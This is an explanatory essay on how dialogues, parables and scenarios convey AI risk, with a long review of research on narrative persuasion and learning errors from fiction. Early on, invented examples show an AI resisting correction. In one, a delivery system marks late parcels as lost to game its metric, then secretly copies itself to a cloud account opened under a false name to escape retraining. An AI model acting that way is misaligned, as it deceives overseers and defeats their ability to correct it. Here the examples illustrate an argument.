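# Dialogue, fiction and scenarios as ways of communicating AI risk

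## What are dialogues, stories and scenarios about AI risk for?

A dramatized argument uses invented speakers or events to present reasoning that an essay would state outright. People who think advanced AI is dangerous have written many, including dialogues, parables, novels, films and imagined histories of the next few years. Some writers want to explain an unfamiliar idea, others to persuade readers, and others to work out how a crisis might unfold before it happens. A work can do well at one of these aims and badly at another.

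AI risk means the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers and governments take this risk seriously, though they disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities. For *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) worked with more than 100 experts to review the evidence on general-purpose AI, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. According to an outside summary, AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the report concluded in February 2026 that AI systems then lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

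AI risk is hard to convey because it lies in the future, has no precedent and rests on a chain of abstract steps. AI has to become capable enough, pursue goals its developers did not intend (which researchers call misalignment) and resist correction, and people have to fail to stop it. *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains why essays on this kind of subject are hard to follow. The vocabulary is new, the ideas are abstract, and readers have never been in the situations described. Anyone can infer from common knowledge that a character will feel hurt if friends leave them out of a party, but few people can use it to fill the gaps in an argument about machine goals.

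### One argument in four forms

The four made-up versions below all describe the middle of that chain, where a capable system pursues an unintended goal and resists correction. The first is exposition, which is text that states claims and reasons directly.

> Developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour that looks right to them. The system may therefore learn a different goal that overlapped with the intended one during training. If it plans well, it will recognise that it would achieve less of its goal if someone changed that goal or shut it down. Unless it also values accepting correction, it has a reason to resist.

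Because every premise is explicit, a doubter can point at "unless" and ask why developers could not train the system to accept correction, or deny that training produces lasting goals. But there is no example of a system resisting, so a newcomer would not know whether "resist" covers refusing, lying or stealing.

> "If it goes wrong, you switch it off," said Ruth. Omar asked whether the system would know that she might. "I suppose so, but why would it care? It isn't alive." "It only has to want the job done," Omar said, "and it can't do the job when it's off." "Then make it want to leave the switch alone." "I'd like to," said Omar, "but how would you check that it had worked?"

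The dialogue adds objections at about the moment a reader would think of them. Ruth's objection that the system isn't alive also improves the argument, because Omar has to explain that the danger doesn't depend on a machine wanting to live. Her last suggestion leaves them with an engineering problem that neither can solve. But the author chose these objections, and Ruth never asks why a system would have a lasting goal at all, which is where a well-informed sceptic would probably begin.

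> A miller hired a stranger to keep the sparrows off the grain. The fewer birds the miller heard at dusk, the more coins the stranger got. The stranger netted the sparrows, then the songbirds, then the cockerels. When the miller came down the hill to end the bargain, the bridge was gone, because a miller who could cross it might have let the birds back in.

This is the easiest of the four to remember and retell. In a few lines, the parable presents a bad measure of success, a literal pursuit of it and a motive for blocking correction. The whole argument depends on an AI system behaving like the stranger, but the parable gives no reason to think that it would.

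> On 14 March 2029, an engineer schedules the delivery company's AI system for retraining on Friday. The system was told to reduce late parcels and has been marking them as lost, because lost parcels do not count as late. On Thursday night it copies itself to a cloud account that it opened in February under a supplier's name, and the retraining goes smoothly the next day.

The scenario entry adds a mechanism and a sequence of events, which raise practical questions such as how the system opened an account and who was watching the outgoing traffic. A security engineer might learn something from trying to answer them. The entry leaves out how likely these events are and how else Thursday could have gone, and its exact date implies more precision than its author has.

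### Narrative, exposition, scenario and forecast

A narrative is an account of connected events, true or invented, that happen to particular characters. *Using narratives and storytelling to communicate science with nonexpert audiences* (Dahlstrom, 2014) gives the usual three ingredients as causality, time and character. Readers of exposition reason from a general claim to particular cases, while readers of a story reason from one case to whatever would have to be true in general for it to happen. Two people can therefore finish the miller's story with different general claims, one about badly chosen incentives and the other about strangers.

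Mar and colleagues mention narrative journalism as a bridge between the two categories, and much writing about AI risk also falls between them. Ruth and Omar are characters to whom almost nothing happens, while the parcel entry has events in order but hardly a character. Most of the experiments on "stories" used texts with all three ingredients, so their results apply only loosely to dialogues and scenarios.

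A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future could go, not necessarily the most likely one. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate change, defines a scenario as a plausible description based on a consistent set of assumptions, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Climate researchers use them to show what would follow from given developments and actions. The glossary also covers outcomes whose probability is low or poorly known, but which planners should consider because the consequences would be so large. Much writing about AI risk relies on the same reasoning.

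A forecast is a statement about the future with a probability attached, so that someone can score it later. An example is "There is a 20% chance that an AI system will copy itself off its developer's computers without permission before the end of 2029." The parcel entry is not a forecast. Its details will almost certainly turn out false, but that will be very little evidence about its author's judgement. Readers can easily miss this difference when a scenario includes dates, as in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of AI development over the following years.

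### Persuasion and understanding

Persuasion means moving a reader's beliefs, attitudes or intentions toward a message's conclusion. Older research defined it by the writer's intent, but the outcome is more useful to look at, since a writer can persuade by accident. Understanding is about what the reader can do afterwards, which can be tested directly.

One test of understanding is to ask the reader to explain the argument together with its best objection. A reader who has understood the parcel entry can explain why retraining threatens the system's goal, and can add that developers might train a system to accept retraining. Saying only that the AI "went rogue" is not enough. A second test is to ask the reader to rate a mix of strong and weak reasons. "It resists because a changed goal means less of the present goal" is a better reason than "it resists because it resents its makers", and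 a reader who rates them equally has taken in the story's mood but missed its argument. A third test is to ask whether the argument applies to a new case, such as a chess program. It hardly applies there, because the program's plans cover only the board and do not include anyone switching it off.

The last test is calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match how often things turn out true. When a well-calibrated person gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A reader may pass the other tests but fail this one, for example by explaining the argument perfectly while being far too sure of its conclusion, or of the opposite.

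An experiment on a medical topic shows why it matters to measure persuasion and understanding separately. Freeman, Tanase and colleagues (2024), in *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?*, gave 1,309 people in Britain the same facts about a fictional drug. Some read a bulleted list. Others read a journalist's account of looking into the drug for a friend with the disease, which the researchers wrote to avoid pushing readers either way. The story readers remembered slightly more (5.80 correct answers out of 10, against 5.55). They did no better on comprehension questions answered with the text in front of them (3.06 out of 5, against 3.01), yet they rated their own understanding higher. They were also less willing to license the drug (58.4 on a 100-point scale, against 63.1), although they did not rate the text as any more intended to persuade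 them.

The story changed a decision and made readers feel they understood more, but it didn't improve their scores on a comprehension test. The test asked only for facts, which is much less demanding than explaining an objection or handling a new case. The researchers suspect that the list's wording affected the result. It mentioned a "significant difference in the risk of blindness", and some readers may not have realised that this meant blindness was a side effect. That explanation doesn't fit well with another of their results, that more story readers (34.4%) than list readers (27.5%) later answered that no one had reported blindness. Their other suggestion, that a story about a friend made the danger feel more real, is at least as plausible.

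Someone who comes to understand a sound argument ought to move toward its conclusion, so persuasion is not in itself a fault. While designing their texts, Freeman and colleagues distinguished persuasion by the facts from persuasion by the format used to present them. A writer who means to inform should worry about the second kind.

### The symmetry test

Readers can also ask whether any of these forms would work as well for a false conclusion. The idea comes from *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a 2017 essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog, Slate Star Codex. Alexander calls a means of persuasion symmetric if it works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. Health officials can film a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer. A tobacco company can film one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos, and who was saved by tobacco-funded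 research. If the film-makers are equally good, the two films will be equally convincing. Alexander considers logical debate asymmetric because, under good conditions, the side with the truth can bring better evidence.

The miller's story fails this test badly. In a reversed version, the miller fears for the bridge and sends the stranger away, and that winter the sparrows eat the seed corn and the village starves. This version took no more work to write, teaches the opposite lesson and is about as convincing. According to Dahlstrom, stories are this easy to reverse because people judge a factual claim by its accuracy but a story by whether it resembles life, so two stories with opposite outcomes can both seem true. The chain of cause and effect also makes a story's ending feel inevitable, even though many other endings were possible. A writer who wanted to reverse the expository version would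 have to openly deny one of its premises.

Exposition can mislead readers too, since an essayist can leave out evidence or slip in a bad premise. Alexander's standard for real debate requires two people who have both chosen to take part, who argue in good faith, and who have no audience to play to. An essay does not meet that standard, and neither does a written dialogue, even if it looks like a debate, because one author controls both speakers.

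Stories can promote false beliefs as well as true ones, though they don't always do so. Conspiracy theories are a natural place to look for this effect because they are narratives too, as Adornetti (2023) points out in *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion*. The evidence there is thinner than one might expect. In one study, people who answered questions after watching an episode of *The X-Files* about a global conspiracy endorsed conspiracy beliefs no more than those who answered before watching it. Adornetti objects that the researchers had not measured what the two groups believed at the start.

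A form that fails the test is weaker evidence for its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Alexander has also questioned the other half of the idea, asking in a later essay, which Play Podcasts reposted, whether the asymmetry is reversed on some issues, so that rational debate leads people astray.

### How to read an effect size

Researchers who compare stories with other texts usually report an effect size, which measures how large a difference or association is, regardless of the original scale. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) explains two common ones, d and r. The first, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores. In the drug experiment, the groups differed by 4.7 points and the spread was about 26, so d was 0.18. The second, r,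 is a correlation. Its square is the share of the variance (the differences among people's scores) associated with which group they were in.

For a worked example, take a figure from Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*. They pooled 37 studies with 7,376 participants and found a correlation of r = .17 between exposure to a narrative and beliefs that agree with it. Squaring .17 gives .029, so exposure accounts for about 3% of the variance in belief. To turn r into d, one can use the formula that appears in *Quality science from quality measurement*:

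d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.34 / 0.985 ≈ 0.35

This conversion assumes groups of equal size. *General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d* gives a fuller formula that accounts for the groups' relative sizes. Under that formula, if only one participant in ten had read the story, the same r would correspond to a d of about 0.58.

The last step turns d into a probability. If one reader of the story and one non-reader are picked at random, the chance that the reader scores higher is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given value, according to easystats' *Convert Standardized Differences to Common Language Effect Sizes*. Here that is Φ(0.244), or roughly 60%. It would be 50% if the story had no effect. For comparison, a random young man is taller than a random young woman 92% of the time. *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* credits this example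 to the psychologists McGraw and Wong, who proposed the measure in 1992. The same calculation gives about 55% for the drug story's effect on decisions and about 53% for its effect on memory.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens warns that these labels are arbitrary and that an effect of 0.1 would matter a great deal if it were a reliable reduction in suicides. An effect's importance also depends on what the scores measure. In the 60% example, a higher score means closer agreement with the story, and someone who scores higher may be no better at explaining why the story might be wrong.

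## How strongly do stories persuade, and by what mechanism?

People who have read or watched a story usually agree with its message somewhat more than people who have not. It is much less certain that stories persuade more than essays making the same case, and any difference is small. Psychologists have three main explanations of how stories persuade, but the evidence for each is weaker than the evidence that stories persuade at all.

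Nearly all of this research measured persuasion, usually through four kinds of outcome, and stories seem to affect some of these more than others. A belief is something a person takes to be true, for example that an AI system could resist shutdown. An attitude is a view for or against something, such as stricter rules for AI developers. An intention is a plan to act, such as writing to a legislator about those rules, and behaviour is the action itself.

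### Stories compared with no message

The meta-analysis (a pooling of many experiments) by Braddock and Dillard found an r of .17 for beliefs, .19 for attitudes (40 studies), .17 for intentions (28 studies) and .23 for behaviour (only 5 studies, with 978 people). The last three are equivalent to d values of about 0.39, 0.35 and 0.47. Some stories worked better than others, and the researchers could not identify why. Neither the medium nor the research design made a difference.

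*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combines 77 newer experiments on radio, television and film, with 24,380 participants in 12 countries. In 63 of them, the comparison group got either no message or an unrelated one. The average persuasive effect was 0.24 standard deviations, which can be read like Cohen's d. The effect was 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in the field, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Programmes designed to change minds did no better than ordinary entertainment (0.23 against 0.24), although the two kinds mostly dealt with different topics.

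### Stories compared with other messages

These figures would help a campaigner decide whether to publish a story or nothing, but they don't show that the effect came from the story form. Suppose support for compulsory testing of AI systems averages 50 points out of 100 among people who read nothing, 57 among people who read an essay, and 59 among people who read a story that makes the same points. The story raises support by nine points, but seven of those come from content it shares with the essay. In the terms Freeman and colleagues used for their drug experiment, only the other two are persuasion by format.

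Most of the effect disappears when researchers compare stories directly with statistics. Across 50 such studies with 13,113 participants, the pooled correlation was .016 (d of about 0.03), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Stories did have an advantage in health messages that urged people to take preventive steps.

An average like this can hide differences between outcomes. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2014), a meta-analysis for designers of health campaigns, reports that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. Its proposed explanation is that statistics, beliefs and attitudes mainly involve thinking, whereas stories and intentions have more to do with feeling. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories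 raised both intentions and perceived risk, especially on video. Statistics affected attitudes only under some conditions, and worked better when they concerned the audience's own area. Perceived risk is probably the outcome that most interests people who write about AI risk, but raising it may make a reader's view of the risk either more or less accurate.

Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, compared stories with non-narrative messages such as brochures and educational material. They included only experiments in which people saw a single message and answered questions straight afterwards and at least once later. Fourteen studies qualified, with 2,834 participants at the first measurement. Stories had an overall advantage of d = 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.05 to 0.24.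 The advantage was 0.17 for attitudes, 0.16 for intentions and 0.02 for beliefs, where the interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis of health messages that found an overall advantage of 0.13.

Stories changed attitudes more than other messages did in this meta-analysis, but less than statistics did in the 2014 one. This may be partly because the comparisons differed, since good statistics are probably more persuasive than a typical brochure. Neither meta-analysis found that stories had an advantage in changing beliefs, so a plain statement of a particular claim about AI might convince readers as well as a story would.

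Rahmani and colleagues also examined 14 comparisons between a story and a non-narrative message with equivalent content. The average advantage for stories was 0.23, about the same as their figure for stories compared with nothing, but the interval ran from −0.13 to 0.60. Taken alone, this result is compatible with either no advantage or a large one. The table gives the main figures as values of d or its near equivalent, and "n.s." marks those the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

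| Source | Story compared with | Beliefs | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard | No story | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | No message or an unrelated one | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Oschatz and Marker, immediately | Non-narrative message | 0.02 (n.s.) | 0.17 | 0.16 | – |
| Oschatz and Marker, after a delay | Non-narrative message | 0.11 (n.s.) | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
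| Rahmani and colleagues | Equivalent non-narrative message | 0.01 (n.s.) | 0.44 (n.s.) | 0.11 (n.s.) | 0.14 (n.s.) |

Neither kind of comparison shows who would have chosen to read the text. Participants sat through whatever the researchers gave them, while outside the laboratory people can skip an essay and watch a film instead. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they reach a larger and more varied audience. In several experiments, participants enjoyed the story more than its non-narrative equivalent. But no experiment in their collection both compared the two forms and let people opt out, so none tested this suggestion.

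### How long the effect lasts

Oschatz and Marker mainly wanted to know what happens over time to a story's persuasive advantage, and they saw a case for three outcomes. It might stay the same, because everything else people read and watch weakens the effects of stories and other messages equally. It might shrink, because people following a plot don't think hard about the argument, and hard thinking makes persuasion last. Or it might grow, because people keep thinking about a good story afterwards.

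After delays of 1 to 180 days, the overall advantage was 0.16, almost the same as at the start. Oschatz and Marker conclude that it persists. But they also found that the advantage shrank as the delay grew, with a coefficient of −0.002, which makes their conclusion less secure. They call this coefficient close to zero, but they measured the delay in days. If it means 0.002 per day, the advantage would fall by about 0.12 over their average delay of 62 days, which is most of the advantage.

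A stable gap between two messages would not show how large a lasting effect either had, because both groups could have drifted back toward their original views by the same amount. The evidence also covers a narrow range of subjects, since 12 of the 14 studies were about health. The seven studies that used fiction showed a delayed advantage of only 0.08, with an interval that just included zero.

Rahmani and colleagues found that stories had an average effect of 0.27 immediately and 0.20 after a delay, compared with no message or an unrelated one. The two averages come from different experiments, so the difference between them is weak evidence of how fast the effect fades. Nearly all the experiments that measured both short-term and long-term effects showed a decline, though a few effects lasted more than a year.

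A single true story can change people's views for weeks. Erik Santoro and colleagues (2025, summarised in Neuroscience News' *Listening Builds Trust, But Stories Change Minds*) had trained canvassers hold ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 people in the United States. The researchers randomised whether the canvasser told a personal story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgement. The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the change was still there five weeks later. Good listening made people less defensive and improved their opinion of the canvasser, but it did not make the story more persuasive. The study compared conversations with and without the story, so it doesn't show that a story persuades more than an argument containing the same facts.

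### Null results and small samples

Some stories don't persuade. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (Nera, Pantazi and Klein, 2018) reports the *X-Files* experiment that Adornetti criticised. In Belgium, 78 people answered questions about conspiracies either before or after watching a 44-minute episode, depending on the last digit of their phone number. Those who had already watched it agreed slightly less with the episode's conspiracy claims (4.35 on a 7-point scale, against 4.83), though chance could explain the difference. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 166 people in Britain, who read a summary and watched the last eight minutes. They found no difference, and the two studies together gave strong evidence against a persuasive effect.

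Random assignment partly addresses Adornetti's complaint about unmeasured starting beliefs, because it should make the groups similar on average, although with only 78 people, chance differences could still matter. Sample size is a more serious weakness. The second experiment had about an 82% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.4, roughly the size Braddock and Dillard's averages suggest, but it could easily have missed one half as large.

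How much a story persuades may also depend on its subject. Nera and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an episode of *Law & Order* increased support for the death penalty, but a film sympathetic to gay marriage did not change opinion on that issue. The researchers who ran it thought viewers were harder to persuade about gay marriage because it was so prominent in American politics at the time. Brooks (2023), in *Engaging Contentious Issues through Narrative Persuasion*, likewise notes that the evidence for persuasion by stories is less consistent on contentious issues. However, the canvassers' story did persuade people on immigration, which is also contentious.

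Small samples make all such failures hard to interpret. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a real effect. A researcher needs about 800 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.14. The studies that Oschatz and Marker pooled averaged about 200 participants. Even if stories do have that advantage over essays, most experiments of this size will miss it, and those that find it will tend to exaggerate it. *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (Sun, Li and Wang, 2025) reviewed 17 meta-analyses from 1997 to 2023 and used the individual effects in them to examine the power of the original studies. Pooling reduces imprecision, but it can't include experiments that nobody published. Oschatz and Marker, and Rahmani and colleagues, checked for missing studies and found little sign of them.

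### Transportation

The best-known explanation of how stories persuade is transportation, or absorption in a story. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) describes it as a process in which attention, mental imagery and feeling all focus on the story's events. Readers lose touch with some of what they know about the real world, so facts that contradict the story are less likely to come to mind. The events feel a little like first-hand experience, which strongly shapes attitudes, and readers become attached to the characters. After the story ends, readers keep some of the beliefs it implied.

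If this is right, more absorbed readers should agree more with what a story implies, and it shouldn't matter much whether they think the story is true. Green and Brock measured absorption with 15 statements, such as "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative" (agreeing with this one lowered the score). In their first three experiments, students read "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death. They then answered questions about things the story only implies, such as how often stabbings happen and whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised. Over the three experiments, the more absorbed readers gave answers closer to the story's implications on every set of questions.

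That is a correlation, and people who already thought the world dangerous might have found the story more gripping. But in a side study of 50 people, Green and Brock had measured beliefs five to nine weeks earlier, and those beliefs did not predict absorption. A better test would change absorption directly, but telling students to imagine themselves as the victim's sister did not reliably raise it, and telling them to look for words too hard for a ten-year-old did not reliably lower it. Several students given the word task said they got caught up in the murder and forgot to look.

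The fourth experiment used a milder story, in which a starving boy and his dog are stranded on an ice floe and neither attacks the other. This time the word search lowered absorption, from 63.8 to 59.0 on a scale from 15 to 105. Green and Brock asked students about loyalty and friendship on a 7-point scale. Those who had read an unrelated story or none averaged 4.50, those who searched for hard words 4.65, and those who read normally 4.86.

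This is the strongest evidence in the paper that absorption causes persuasion, but the students who were searching for words also remembered the story slightly less well. They may have agreed with it less because they had taken in less of it. When Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a true-or-false memory test, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant. It remained significant when they adjusted instead for the number of story elements that students mentioned in their own notes.

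The results fit the second prediction better. Across all four experiments, labelling a story as fact or fiction made no consistent difference to absorption or beliefs. Many readers of the murder story forgot which label they had seen, so students in the last experiment had to confirm the label before reading, but it still made no difference. Stating at the top of an AI scenario that its events are invented may therefore do little to limit the scenario's influence.

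In the seven studies Oschatz and Marker could use to test the mechanism, transportation explained little of stories' persuasive advantage over other messages. Stories absorbed people more than the alternatives did (a path of 0.21), but absorption was only weakly related to persuasion (0.05). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.01, while the rest of the advantage, 0.13, did not pass through absorption. They found no reliable indirect effect at the later measurement. These estimates are rough because they rest on so few studies.

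Absorption also depends on the reader and the situation, as well as the text (Green and Appel, 2024). In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read a story about a gay man at a reunion of his college fraternity, and those who found it more realistic were more absorbed. Nera and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that people are more easily absorbed in a story when they already know something about its subject. A newcomer to AI risk may therefore find a story about it less gripping than a specialist does.

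### Identification with characters

Viewers can be absorbed in a story without identifying with a character. Identification means imagining oneself as the character and taking on their feelings and goals. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi (2010), in *Explaining the Effects of Narrative in an Entertainment Television Program*, cite an experiment that distinguished absorption from identification. Telling viewers in advance what would happen changed how absorbed they were but not how much they identified with the character, while giving them flattering or unflattering background about the character changed identification but not absorption.

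Viewers who identify with a character should feel a danger more personally, since they go through it with someone who turns out to be vulnerable. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi tested this with 367 students, who watched either a television drama about an unplanned teenage pregnancy or a non-narrative programme on the same subject. Students who identified with the drama's characters felt more vulnerable to an unplanned pregnancy, but only in a second survey two weeks later. Nera and colleagues describe another test, in which people who had just seen *Camino*, a film critical of the Catholic organisation Opus Dei, had more negative attitudes toward the organisation than people who had not yet seen the film. Identification with the main character mediated the effect.

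A writer can't fully control which character a reader identifies with. *The X-Files* pairs Mulder, who believes in the conspiracy, with the more sceptical Scully. In Nera and colleagues' first experiment, viewers with a stronger general belief in conspiracies were more likely to identify with Mulder. A reader who doubts that AI is dangerous may likewise side with the doubter in a story, and then learn mainly how that character would reply.

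### Reduced counterarguing

The third explanation builds on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of how people respond to open persuasion. In this model, people who are willing and able to think about a message weigh its arguments, and opinions formed this way last longer. But people who dislike the conclusion can use the same effort to think of objections. *Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood* (Slater and Rouner, 2002) extended the model to stories. Viewers who are absorbed in a drama and identify with its characters have less reason to argue with its message, because arguing would interrupt something they enjoy. Stories should therefore have their greatest advantage with people who would reject an open argument. The *Law & Order* result fits, since after the episode viewers' general politics no longer predicted their support for the death penalty.

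Green and Brock looked for the same process by asking readers of "Murder at the Mall" to circle anything that rang false. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average, and the less absorbed half about 10. It is unclear which caused which, because noticing false details also makes it hard to stay absorbed. Noticing a false detail is also different from noticing a bad argument, since someone could find every line of the story believable and still object that one killing doesn't show what psychiatric patients are like in general.

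Moyer-Gusé and Nabi measured counterarguing against the message itself. Students who identified with the characters counterargued less, as the theory predicts, but those who were more absorbed in the drama counterargued more, contrary to the theory. The drama also reduced reactance, the urge to resist when one feels pushed, partly because students did not see it as an attempt to persuade them. This way of reducing resistance depends more on hiding the story's purpose than on absorbing the audience.

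In Nera and colleagues' second experiment, people who found the episode's plot more plausible counterargued much less (r = −.67), while how closely people paid attention was barely related to how much they counterargued (r = −.08). Attention is only one part of absorption, but these results suggest that a believable plot reduces counterarguing more than a gripping one does.

If stories persuade by making readers argue back less, that would be a poor sign for understanding. Green and Brock asked students to list the thoughts they had while reading a story about a murder. The students wrote reactions like "Horrifying" and worries about the victim's sister. Hardly any listed a thought for or against the beliefs the story supported, even though the more absorbed readers agreed with them more.

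## Do readers of stories understand more, and do they learn errors too?

A reader can agree with a story without learning anything from it, and psychologists have mostly studied the two in separate experiments. To study learning, they give people either a story or an essay, then test what those people remember or can work out. People usually do somewhat better after a story than after an essay. But readers also pick up false information from stories, and some then believe they knew it all along.

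### Memory and comprehension

Mar and colleagues pooled 150 comparisons between stories and essays, from 37 articles with 33,078 participants. Scores on tests of memory and comprehension were on average 0.55 standard deviations higher for stories. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen story reader would outscore a randomly chosen essay reader about 65% of the time. The gap looked larger for memory (0.72) than for comprehension (0.48), though chance could explain the difference.

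About three-quarters of the participants came from a single article about a reading test, so the evidence is narrower than the total number of participants suggests. The results also varied enormously, and Mar and colleagues estimated that 98% of the variation reflected real differences between the comparisons. In one experiment, people scored 38% on a memory test after a story and 24% after an essay. In another, people scored 64% on comprehension after a story and 76% after an essay. Mar and colleagues checked seven possible explanations, including the readers' age and the difficulty of the texts, and none reliably accounted for the variation. The average is therefore a poor guide to how any particular story about AI would compare with an essay.

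Some results unfavourable to stories may also be missing. Less precise studies of memory tended to find larger advantages for stories, as one would expect if small studies with disappointing results often went unpublished. Comprehension studies showed no such pattern. Mar and colleagues obtained two unpublished studies, and essays did slightly better than stories in all six comparisons in those studies.

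For anyone writing about AI risk, the biggest limitation is that most researchers did not match the content of the two texts. The stories may have had easier subjects, and a writer who wants to explain misalignment can't switch to an easier one. Only 42 of the comparisons, from eight studies, tried to control for content. Their average was almost the same as the overall one (0.57), but the data were compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a very large advantage for stories. In the drug experiment by Freeman and colleagues, where both texts contained the same facts, the story improved memory slightly but did not improve comprehension.

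### Drawing inferences

Readers also have to infer what a text leaves unstated. For example, if a student forgets to set an alarm and misses a morning class, the reader has to infer that the student overslept. Clinton, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Inferential comprehension differences between narrative and expository texts*, pooled 19 studies of this skill, with 1,714 participants. Readers drew more correct inferences from stories than from expository texts, with an average advantage of 0.36. The table compares this with the main results on memory and comprehension.

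| What researchers tested | Source | Comparisons | Advantage for stories | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and comprehension together | Mar and colleagues | 150 | 0.55 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| Memory | Mar and colleagues | 57 | 0.72 | 0.43 to 1.01 |
| Comprehension | Mar and colleagues | 93 | 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.75 |
| Either, with content controlled | Mar and colleagues | 42 | 0.57 | −0.13 to 1.27 |
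| Either, after a delay | Mar and colleagues | 14 | 0.53 | −0.31 to 1.36 |
| Inference | Clinton and colleagues | 38 | 0.36 | 0.07 to 0.66 |

The advantage of stories for drawing inferences may reverse when the wording is the same. In four of the studies, the two groups read either the same text or texts that shared the critical sentences, and in three of the four, readers drew better inferences from the expository version. Clinton and colleagues describe one researcher who gave everyone the same text but told some people it was a news report and others it was a literary story. Those who expected news built a better mental picture of what the text described. A likely reason is that people who read for information set themselves a higher standard for making sense of each sentence, so calling a text a story may make people read it less carefully. Four studies are too few to settle the matter,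 but they suggest that stories are easier mainly because their subjects and structure are familiar.

These tests are also much easier than tests of whether a reader understands an argument about AI. Mar and colleagues counted results from free recall and comprehension questions, and a reader could do well on both without being able to state the best objection to what the text implied.

Factual texts can leave readers with wrong ideas too. In a school experiment, *It's Easy to Put Oneself in the Shoes of Others* compared pupils who read a factual text about life in Egypt with pupils who read personal accounts. When the first group listed the key points, their average number of misconceptions rose from 0.47 before the lesson to 1.88. In the second group it rose only from 0.63 to 0.79. The researchers suspected that the difference came from the particular texts used, so another factual text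 might have led to fewer misconceptions.

### False facts from short stories

A novel can mix real places, history and science with invented events. Psychologists have tested what happens when some of the apparently real information is wrong. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories containing correct and incorrect facts, then take a general-knowledge test. In experiments of this kind, some readers might see a sentence in which a character dreams of crossing the Pacific, correctly described as the largest ocean. Other readers see the same sentence with the Atlantic instead, or with no ocean named. The test later includes the question "What is the world's largest ocean?"

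People were more likely to give an answer, right or wrong, if they had read it in a story. Reading the stories repeatedly strengthened the effect. Participants knew they were using the stories, yet they also became more likely to think they had known the answers before the experiment. This happened even with wrong answers that people rarely gave unless they had read the story.

In a later experiment with similar stories, 72 undergraduates were told to leave a question blank rather than guess. They gave a particular wrong answer 5% of the time when the story had named no answer, and 37% of the time when the story had stated that wrong answer. Correct answers also fell from 31% to 21% after the false version, so it probably displaced some knowledge that readers already had. When the story had stated the correct answer, readers gave it 51% of the time. Marsh, Butler and Umanath (2012), in *Using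 Fictional Sources in the Classroom*, describe fiction as both a useful way to teach accurate information and a potent source of misinformation.

Knowing a fact beforehand only partly protects readers from learning a story's errors about it. *More than true or false* describes an experiment in which people answered simple knowledge questions two weeks before they read stories containing plausible errors on the same points. Researchers need the earlier test to tell whether a story replaced something a reader knew or filled a gap in their knowledge.

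Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tried three ways to make readers more careful. In the first experiment, they warned students that the stories might contain errors, but the students relied on the stories just as much. In the second, they warned everyone and gave some people stories written for 12-year-olds, which should have left more attention for spotting mistakes but didn't help either. In the third, readers pressed a key whenever they noticed an error. This reduced but did not eliminate the errors they later repeated. According to Dreyer (2013), in *Research Bulletin*, readers still repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed while reading.

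That last figure is low, which suggests that readers pick up errors mainly because they do not notice them. Readers can check a story's facts but seldom do unless reminded at every sentence. Extra time does not make them check, and it may make the problem worse, since readers reproduced more errors when the psychologists slowed down the stories.

### Do false beliefs grow with time?

A reader who doubts a claim because it came from a novel may come to believe it more after forgetting the source. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) tested for it in Germany with a 19-page story about a student's kidnapping. Its characters made 16 claims about the real world, half of them false. One version included the claim that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Fifty-eight people read the story and 23 read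 an unrelated one. About half rated their agreement with the claims the same day, and the rest did so two weeks later.

On the points the story got wrong, readers tested the same day endorsed the truth less than the comparison group did, by 0.34 points on a 9-point scale. After two weeks the difference was 0.61 points. The story's true claims had no reliable effect at either time, probably because most people already believed them. False claims also made readers slightly less certain of their answers at first, but this effect had almost disappeared two weeks later. Appel and Richter concluded that readers had absorbed the false claims into their general knowledge. Readers who enjoyed hard thinking were no less influenced than the rest.

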